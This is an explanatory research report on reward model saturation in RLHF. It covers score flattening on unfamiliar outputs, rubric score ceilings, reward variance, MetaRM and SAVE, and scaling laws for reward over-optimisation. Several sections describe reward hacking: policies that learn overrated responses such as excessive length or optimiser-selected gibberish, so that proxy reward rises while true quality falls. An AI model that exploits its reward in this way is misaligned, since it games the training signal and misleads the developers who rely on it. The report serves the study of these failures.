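# Reward model saturation on unfamiliar outputs and its effect on policy learning

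## Reward models, policies and the several meanings of saturation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to track how highly people would rate the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

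Training eventually leads the policy to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which are called unfamiliar or out-of-distribution. In this report, reward model saturation mainly means that the scores of unfamiliar responses bunch together, so the policy can no longer learn from them which of its responses are better. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether some other error in the scores does more damage.

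Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preferences they have collected, then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the instruction step, preference data on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and developers mix learned rewards with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, but the three-step version is enough to show where saturation begins.

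### From preference pairs to scores

A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a scoring rule, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B to depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

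The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

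The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3 points, and more than 0.69 when the preferred response scores lower.

### One prompt, four responses, one update

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy writes four responses. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, assume these are the only responses it can write, each starts with a probability of 25%, and the policy stores one adjustable number per response.

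| Response | Score | Mean score of the other three | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 2.00 | 0.00 | +2.00 | 25% | 38% |
| B: correct but rambling | 1.25 | 0.25 | +1.00 | 25% | 30% |
| C: vague | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 25% | 18% |
| D: wrong | −1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 25% | 14% |

The advantage of a response is its score minus a baseline, here the average score of the other three. Lambert describes this as the "leave-one-out" version of the policy gradient, the family of algorithms most used in RLHF. For each response, the algorithm finds the direction to move the policy's parameters that makes the response more likely, multiplies that direction by the response's advantage, and averages the results over the sample. This makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.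 A step size of 1 changes the probabilities to those in the last column and raises the policy's expected score from 0.50 to 0.95.

Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The standard objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it began, and β sets the price of moving. In the example the update produces a KL divergence of 0.07. At β = 0.05, the value that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues used in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the penalty comes to less than 0.004, against a gain in score of 0.45. Early movement is nearly free. The penalty bites later, when the policy has gone a long way and further gains in score are small.

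Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the loss stay the same. The baseline also rises by 10, so the advantages remain +2, +1, −1 and −2 and the policy update does not change. Pairwise training only compares responses to the same prompt, so it cannot determine the overall level of the scores for any prompt. A score of 2.00 therefore means nothing on its own, and a reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount does not harm the policy. Scoring unfamiliar outputs too high matters only if it raises some responses to a prompt relative to others.

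### Why the policy leaves the reward model's data

In the standard pipeline, the preference pairs come from the starting policy. After one update in the example, response A is 1.5 times as common as it was in the data. Real training repeats this update many times, and there are too many possible texts to list, so a response that the starting policy would produce once in a billion attempts, and that no rater saw, can become typical. Language models give every possible text some probability above zero, so unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. The gap between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it has to score is called distribution shift.

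*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states the problem formally. It compares the reward model that achieves the lowest possible loss on pairs from the starting policy, given unlimited data, with the one that achieves the lowest possible loss on pairs from the current policy. On the current policy's responses, the first model can do no better than the second, and in general the two are equally good only at the first training step. Collecting more pairs from the starting policy does not close the gap, because those pairs do not come from the current policy. The argument rests on an assumption that is safe for present systems, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, since a model that did would be the best one for every policy.

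The KL penalty limits the shift by keeping the policy near the region where the reward model has data, but it does not prevent it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) stresses that good prediction on the original pairs guarantees little, because optimisation moves the policy towards whatever regions score well, including those where the reward model had few or no examples. Neither this argument nor the inequality of Ackermann and colleagues shows how the scores go wrong. The inequality shows that the old reward model fits the new responses no better than a fresh one would, and usually worse, which is compatible with scores that are too close together, too high, or in the wrong order.

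Much of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which a large, trusted "gold" reward model replaces human raters as the source of preferences for training a smaller "proxy" model. The experimenters train the policy on the proxy reward and use the gold reward to check whether the policy's responses are really improving.

### Ranking well and separating well

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines two measurements that recur in the dispute. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward, regardless of how far apart the scores are. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across one policy's responses to one prompt, regardless of whether the scores put those responses in the right order. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses.

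The same four responses, whose true order is A, B, C, D, show how far the two can come apart. One reward model gives these scores:

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

All six pairs are in the right order, so accuracy is 100%. If the policy writes each response a quarter of the time, the reward variance is 0.00025. Another reward model gives these:

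| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.00 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −1.00 |

This reward model ranks the vague answer above the rambling but correct one, so it orders only five pairs in six correctly. But its reward variance is 1.41, more than five thousand times as large. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance can slow policy training however accurate the reward model is.

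Variance depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so comparing the variances of different reward models means little unless their scores are on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry model, however, gives score gaps a meaning by converting them into preference probabilities. Under that model, the bunched scores imply that a rater would prefer the correct answer A to the wrong answer D only 51% of the time. If raters in fact nearly always prefer A, the reward model has understated a real difference, which is a more serious problem than having small numbers.

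Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the scores in the worked example stay the same but the policy writes A 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the variance falls from 1.41 to 0.14. A drop in reward variance during training may therefore mean only that the policy has settled on one kind of answer, and is not enough on its own to show a fault in the reward model.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which responses it is measured on. Benchmarks usually measure accuracy off-policy, on responses from other sources, while training applies the reward model to on-policy responses, which are sampled from the current policy. Razin and colleagues point out that a high benchmark score can be misleading when the two sets of responses differ.

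### Four things called saturation

Researchers use "saturation" to mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

This report is mainly about **flattening on unfamiliar outputs**. The scores of different responses to one prompt move closer together than their quality warrants because the responses are unlike the reward model's training data. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the scores bunch together, that the responses still differ in quality, and that the bunching gets worse with distance from the training data.

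**A score ceiling** appears on bounded scales. Many developers now use a prompted language model as the judge, often with a list of criteria (a rubric), and it returns a mark out of ten or the fraction of criteria met. Responses that get full marks tie. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this score saturation and measures it in machine translation. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each candidate translation alone, it gave the top mark to between 28% and 64% of candidates, depending on the test set. When it marked the candidates for a sentence together, the range fell to between 22% and 40%, so some of the ties came from marking candidates separately. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small judge gave full marks to 95.5% of the responses sampled from the policy.

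Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses in a group get the same score, their advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Such ties can also become more common during training. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trained a model to answer medical questions, the share of tied groups rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, when 85% of the ties were at the maximum score.

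This affects the policy in the same way as flattening, but it can happen without unfamiliar outputs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) attributes the ties it found to a policy that had improved until its responses met a fixed rubric. A Bradley-Terry score has no built-in maximum, so an ordinary reward model cannot hit this kind of ceiling.

**The flat ends of the sigmoid** come up in two places, one of which is the reward model's loss. *APLOT* (2025) derives the slope of this loss with respect to the score gap as σ(gap) − 1. The slope's size is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3 points and 0.002 when it leads by 6, so the reward model learns little more from pairs it already separates widely. This doesn't cap the scores the model later gives, because they don't pass through the sigmoid unless a developer adds one.

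There may still be an indirect link to flattening. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of each update also depends on the distance between the two responses in the reward model's internal representation. Pairs with similar representations get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly, which could leave it poor at separating similar responses. However, the derivation concerns training pairs and does not show what happens on unfamiliar ones.

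Saturation can also come from a deliberate transform of the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train the policy on the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Raising a response's score from the reference level to one point above it adds 0.23 to the transformed reward, while raising it from five points above to six adds 0.004. They flatten the top of the curve because they regard very high scores as the least worth pursuing. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which would otherwise make a fixed curve treat prompts differently for no reason.

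**A plateau in final policy quality** is observed across whole training runs and isn't direct evidence about individual scores. *It Takes Two* (2024) trained ten reward models and ten policies of varying quality on questions and answers from StackExchange, and found that beyond some threshold a better reward model no longer produced a better final policy. Malik and colleagues found a similar plateau with 17 reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the group's benchmark, and suited the policy being trained, produced policies of similar quality. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's produced much worse policies, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark.

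Flattening could produce such a plateau, but so could a policy that has reached the limit of its abilities or a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Another of their results suggests that reward models with higher benchmark scores were still better at judging responses. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from one fixed policy, benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The plateau therefore seems to involve the training itself. Separately, performance can level off within a single run. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that the reward kept climbing even though performance on most reasoning tasks levelled off early.

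### Three views of what goes wrong

On one view, reward models flatten unfamiliar outputs: the scores of good and bad responses converge, and the policy loses its guide.

A competing view is that some unfamiliar outputs score too high and the policy learns to produce them. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the gold reward peaked at 31% and then fell while the proxy reward rose to 72%.

The remaining view is that reward models distinguish good responses from bad ones well enough, and that the damage comes from errors in scoring the best responses, which are the kind a successful policy learns to produce.

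A single reward model could make all three errors on different prompts. The dispute is about which error is common once training has shifted the policy, and which harms the policy most.

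## The view that scores flatten on unfamiliar outputs

Scores might flatten because neural networks often make nearly the same prediction for all inputs far from their training data. If reward models do this too, their scores for good and bad responses will differ less and less as training moves the policy away from that data. Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance can slow training even when the reward model ranks every response correctly, so the policy could stall while it still had plenty to learn.

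### Why predictions drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as test inputs became less familiar, networks' predictions moved towards a constant, and so towards one another. This constant is the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that gives the lowest average loss on the training data if the network has to ignore its input. It is the average label for a network trained with squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier. Machine learning researchers had generally expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and to make confident mistakes.

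The pattern appeared with three losses and across eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon product reviews. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurred faces, and others natural, such as sketches in place of photographs. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers with cross-entropy and regression networks with a Gaussian loss, which has the network predict both a value and a margin of error. The networks closest to a reward model were trained with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The Gaussian networks predicted a larger margin of error as the inputs became stranger, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that outputs just shrink towards zero.

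To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish the training data from the test data. The score is the classifier's average confidence on the test data, which ranges from 0.5 when it cannot distinguish the two sets to 1 when it always can. The measure is imperfect because a test set of one distinctive kind of training example would score as unfamiliar even though the network handles such examples well. Some of the drift on text may come from how the researchers selected the reviews. To strengthen the shift, they kept only reviews from new users that their model had misclassified, and a classifier's mistakes tend to be its less confident predictions, which are already nearer the constant.

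Each layer of the reward model multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Under the proposed mechanism, training leaves the weights sensitive mainly to the few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication produces a smaller result. The shrinkage accumulates across layers until the biases, which are the same for every input, largely determine the output.

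Kang and colleagues tested each step of this explanation in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, feature magnitudes in the later layers fell, and so did the share of each feature vector lying along the weights' main directions. The biases alone would produce an output close to the optimal constant. The researchers found similar trends in small image networks that rescale their internal states as they run, even though rescaling might seem to prevent any shrinking. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use the same kind of rescaling.

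They also found two exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which are images altered to make a classifier fail, moved predictions further from the constant. The features also grew larger instead of smaller, possibly because the alterations had aligned the inputs with the network's weights. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates rose when the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

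Both exceptions are problems for the flattening view. Reinforcement learning searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, so a trained policy's responses may resemble adversarial images more than blurred ones. A reward model that had learned to associate length with quality might keep raising its scores as responses get longer, much as the age network did with noise. Some networks also extrapolate in a straight line without levelling off, which supports the rival view that unfamiliar outputs score too high.

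### What the drift implies for pairwise training

Suppose a reward model ignores its input and gives every response the same score c. The gap between the two responses in any training pair is then zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss is

−log σ(c − c) = −log ½ = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

The constant c cancels out of the pairwise loss, so the loss does not determine where the scores should settle, whereas squared error favors one constant over all others. The constant can also differ between prompts, because pairwise training does not fix the overall level of each prompt's scores.

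In practice that level can carry some information about quality, though it does not affect the policy update. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used three pairwise-trained reward models to select responses from a pool spanning many prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the selected responses less helpful by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

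For the policy, what matters is what happens to the differences. Write the score as

r(x, y) = c(x) + s · d(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, d the part of the score that depends on the response, and s the fraction of it that survives on unfamiliar inputs. As s falls towards zero, every gap shrinks in proportion and every implied preference moves towards 50%. The advantages shrink in proportion to s, and the reward variance in proportion to s².

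In the example of the four answers about the sky, s = 0.1 would cut the lead of the correct answer A over the wrong answer D from 3 points to 0.3. The implied probability that a rater prefers A would drop from 95% to 57%, and the same policy update would raise A's share from 25% to 26% instead of 38%. The order of the answers would not change, so a reward model's scores could flatten badly without reducing its accuracy, as long as they flattened equally for all responses.

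If some responses are more familiar than others, flattening can also change their ranking. Unfamiliar responses score close to the constant, while familiar ones spread out above and below it. Good unfamiliar responses therefore score too low and bad ones too high, so the mechanism that flattens scores also inflates some of them.

This view is inferred from the behaviour of other networks. Kang and colleagues trained image networks and DistilBERT, a small language model, on individually labelled examples. They did not train on pairs or test a large reward model.

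In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer to a trivia or exam question was correct (1) or not (0). They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model answered it badly. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the training data and all false in another. In both versions, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. As test questions became less familiar, predictions moved towards 1 after training on the first version and towards 0 after training on the second, whether the answer being judged was right or wrong.

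The experiment shows scores flattening in a reward model built on a language model, and it shows that the examples the model finds hard can determine the level at which they flatten. But the model was trained on labels for single answers, not pairs, and the unfamiliarity came from facts it did not know, whereas reinforcement learning produces unfamiliar ways of responding. The level at which scores settle can also be a problem. On biographies and plot summaries, for example, the scores from a reward model trained on another system's responses drifted far too high.

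A reward model trained on pairs can still score two responses differently when it cannot judge their content. If longer responses usually win in its training data, it can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher. The derivation predicts equal scores only where superficial cues such as length don't help predict which response is preferred.

### A narrowing spread during reinforcement learning

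The most direct evidence comes from *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University. The researchers picked 1,000 prompts at random, sampled two responses to each from the policy, and took the difference between the two scores. The variance of these differences, which is twice the average reward variance, fell as reinforcement learning went on, so the reward variance on the policy's own outputs fell too. The researchers concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell those outputs apart.

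*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem and remedy. The two papers share many authors and an identical set of win rates, so they amount to one body of evidence. Part II also reports that the reward model separated preferred from rejected responses poorly even before the policy changed. On ordinary preference data, its internal representations of the two kinds of response overlapped heavily, and so did their scores. Training the reward model longer raised both sets of scores without widening the gap.

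Some of that overlap is probably justified, because two responses should get similar scores when people often disagree about which is better. The same paper cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

The Fudan measurement shows that scores bunch together more as training proceeds, but not that the responses still differed in quality as much as before. The policy's answers may have grown more alike, which is how *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) explains a fall in the standard deviation of rewards from about 1.8 to 0.6 on school mathematics problems. To distinguish this from flattening by the reward model, a researcher would need to compare the score gaps of response pairs from early in training with those of pairs from late in training, using pairs that a trusted grader judged to differ equally in quality.

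### How MetaRM tries to restore the spread

MetaRM retrains the reward model so that it separates the current policy's responses, without collecting new preference labels. It relies on a quantity that Dou and colleagues call the difference loss, although the method tries to raise it. For k responses to one prompt with scores r₁ to r_k, it is

J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|) over all pairs of responses.

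Each retraining step then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs from the original preference data, and a batch of prompts with unlabelled responses from the current policy.
2. Compute J on the policy's responses.
3. Move the reward model's parameters θ a small step in the direction that raises J, which gives temporary parameters θ′ = θ + η∇J, where η is the step size.
4. Compute the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss L on the labelled pairs, using θ′.
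5. Find the direction that lowers this loss at θ′, apply that change to the original θ, and discard θ′.

For a small η, the loss in step 4 is approximately L(θ) + η(∇L · ∇J). Lowering it favours parameters where a change that improves the fit to the labelled pairs also spreads out the scores of the policy's responses. Dou and colleagues describe this as learning more from the labelled pairs that help to separate the new responses. No term in the approximate loss directly rewards a large J at the parameters the method keeps, so the scores have to be measured to find out whether they spread.

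MetaRM's score differences were more widely spread than the ordinary reward model's, most of which lay below 0.2 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original preference data stayed about the same. But the researchers did not report accuracy on the new policy's responses, where MetaRM is supposed to help.

They alternated this retraining with reinforcement learning for four or five rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. After each round, GPT-4 and human raters compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model on 100 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained policy won, first as judged by GPT-4 and then as judged by the human raters.

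| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 / 48 | 39 / 44 | 51 / 54 |
| 2 | 65 / 63 | 62 / 65 | 55 / 57 |
| 3 | 69 / 72 | 73 / 69 | 67 / 63 |
| 4 | 64 / 68 | 67 / 65 | 78 / 77 |
| 5 | – | – | 72 / 69 |

The gains over the early rounds are large. In a separate comparison, MetaRM's best round also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. On helpfulness, human raters preferred MetaRM on 67 prompts and the ordinary policy on 5. Part of this lead may come from extra training and from choosing the best of several MetaRM rounds.

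In the last round every win rate fell, by between 4 and 8 points. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, so no single fall is convincing. The losses on helpfulness are stronger evidence, because human raters preferred the starting model on 2 prompts after round three and on 12 after round four. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while the policy's perplexity, a measure of how predictable its text is, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues took this as a sign that the reward was no longer entirely reliable. When reward rises while judged quality falls, the pattern is that of over-optimisation, and it appeared here despite a remedy designed to prevent flattening.

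### Wider gaps without better rankings

The difference loss is limited because J depends on how far apart the scores are but not on which response has which score. For four responses, J is 0.375 when all the scores tie and approaches 0.75 as they spread out. The scores in the introduction that were close together (0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48) give 0.379, while the more widely spaced ones (2.00, 1.25, −0.25 and −1.00) give 0.617. Reversing the order, so that the wrong answer gets 2.00 and the correct one −1.00, also gives 0.617. In MetaRM, only the labelled pairs train the reward model to rank responses correctly, and those pairs come from the old distribution.

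In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reward model widens the score gaps between unlabelled responses with no such anchor. As a baseline for their own method, they took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response in each group from the policy, treated them as preferred and rejected, and trained the reward model to score them further apart. Average accuracy on six benchmarks started at 76.0% and ended at 76.0% or 76.1%, depending on the policy. On JudgeBench, which tests judgements of difficult responses, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.7%.

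Their explanation is that the top and bottom responses are sometimes equally good or equally wrong. The update then pushes apart scores that should be equal, and the reward model learns to separate the responses by superficial features. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards those features, which is worse than giving it no guidance.

Their own method, SAVE, is more selective. It trains the reward model to predict the average score for each prompt, drops responses that score close to that average and pushes the scores of the rest further from it. Average accuracy rose to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with a stronger one, again without new labels, compared with 76.4% from further training on existing labelled pairs. When the researchers replaced the learned prediction with the group's actual average score, accuracy fell to about 69%. Widening gaps can therefore raise accuracy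 slightly or lower it substantially, depending on which gaps the method widens. None of these benchmarks measures ranking on responses from a policy late in its training, so the results do not show whether SAVE repairs flattening there.

### Newer evidence on shifted outputs

Work from 2025 and 2026 more often examines accuracy, stability or calibration on shifted outputs than the spread of scores, so it bears on flattening only indirectly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers training a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, because the rewards were inaccurate or misleading. Larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled the policy's unfamiliar responses better. This confirms that distribution shift causes harm in practice. But flat scores would be more likely to make training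 stall than collapse, so the collapses are at least as much evidence of wrong scores as of scores that were too close together.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which compute the score from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the words of the response. According to its mathematical analysis, an ordinary reward model's score depends mainly on the model's internal representation of the response, so a paraphrase with a similar representation should get a similar score. In tests with six language models, ordinary reward models usually ranked paraphrased and translated responses more accurately than implicit ones did. New wording alone may therefore not be enough to flatten the scores. The response's internal representation has to be unfamiliar to the reward model,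 and measures of how far the policy has moved, such as the KL divergence, do not capture that.

The most recent result is evidence against general flattening, though in a narrow setting. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. In each run, it checked 25,600 answers from the changing policy against an answer key. The judge's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 7 percentage points on average, and the gap between average reward and true accuracy barely changed over 100 training steps. Good calibration does not rule out flattening, because a judge that gave every answer the same probability would be calibrated if that probability matched the average accuracy. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, is more informative because it also penalises failure to separate right answers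 from wrong ones. It was 0.077, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 50%.

In the same runs, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The policy got almost no usable signal from these groups, but nearly equal rewards were the right result because the answers did not differ in correctness.

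## The view that unfamiliar outputs are scored too high

Flat scores give the policy nothing to learn from, but when some bad responses are scored too high, the policy learns to produce them and gets worse with more training.

Reinforcement learning favours responses that score well, whereas Kang, Setlur and colleagues chose their blurred images without regard to the predictions they would get. A reward model could therefore give most unfamiliar responses nearly the same score and still mislead the policy, if it scores a few too high and training finds them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a leading reward model scored random text far below good answers, but gibberish that an optimiser had selected for its score ranked above them.

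### Gold and proxy scores under growing pressure

The main evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment that most later studies follow. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for validation.

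They then raised the proxy score in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, with no KL penalty in most runs. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the correct answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Scores on single prompts are this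 erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a slower decline. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The gold score rose less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

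### The fitted curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Their formulas are

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a governs the early gains, and b governs how soon they shrink and reverse. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

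The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gold score is a²/(4b). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
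| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten samples bring most of the gain, and going from 147 to 60,000 loses a third of it.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the gold score is 1.8. The gold score would return to its starting level at a KL divergence of about 148. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize against a reward model.

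Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory required them. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to 1,000 samples, then accurately predicted the results at up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

### Whether the proxy score levels off or climbs

If the reward model's scores flatten, the proxy score should rise more and more slowly and then level off, because the policy can no longer find responses that score much higher than those it already produces. The gold score should also level off or drift. If the reward model scores some responses too high, the proxy score should keep rising while the gold score falls.

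The data are consistent with inflated scores. Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy score, but for both methods it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Curves fitted to the early scores underestimated later growth, whereas they would have overestimated it if the score had been levelling off.

This does not rule out flattening within each batch of responses. The proxy score in these experiments is an average over all the policy's responses at one stage of training, while flattening concerns the differences between those responses' scores. Dou and colleagues found that these differences narrowed during runs in which the average reward rose. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale even small differences into full-sized updates.

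In the best-of-n results, all the candidates come from the starting policy, whose responses supplied the reward model's training pairs, so a chosen response is unusual because of its extreme score. These curves show that the reward model overrates rare high-scoring responses. Only the reinforcement learning curves show what happens once the policy has moved away from its starting point.

Overrating alone does not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting the highest proxy scores then favours high noise as well as quality, and a response 2 points above the mean proxy score is expected to be only 1 point above the mean gold score. Stricter selection widens the gap between the two scores but still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues use this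 result to argue that such noise can slow progress without reversing it. They attribute most of the fall to relationships that hold in the training data but not outside it, such as a link between length and quality, though they did not test this interpretation separately.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n, given some regularity conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. Which of these happens depends on how true quality varies with the proxy score and has to be determined by experiment.

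The OpenAI set-up may also make the fall look larger or smaller than it would be with human raters. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may overrate some of the same responses, which would hide part of the decline in quality. But the gold model is also a network scoring unfamiliar responses. If its scores drifted back towards a constant, the gold curve would fall from its peak even if the responses had not become worse. Other researchers have since used the same set-up to test ensembles and other remedies, so both uncertainties apply to their results.

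### Why a score can keep rising

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* when a network's output grows without limit on unfamiliar inputs and when it levels off. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divide the space of inputs into regions and apply one linear formula in each. Far from the training data, there are no examples to change the formula, so the network continues its last slope indefinitely.

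Small networks trained to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3 illustrate this. The slope at the upper edge of that range is about 6, and a ReLU network that continues at that slope predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36. The outputs of networks built from sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The most relevant case is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but a network usually combines units that grow in opposite directions. Of 15 trained GELU networks, 14 had outputs that kept growing in both directions.

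In this example the straight line ends up too low because the true curve steepens. A reward model that kept raising its scores with length would instead score very long answers too high, because at some point longer answers stop being better. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, optimised policies produced very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

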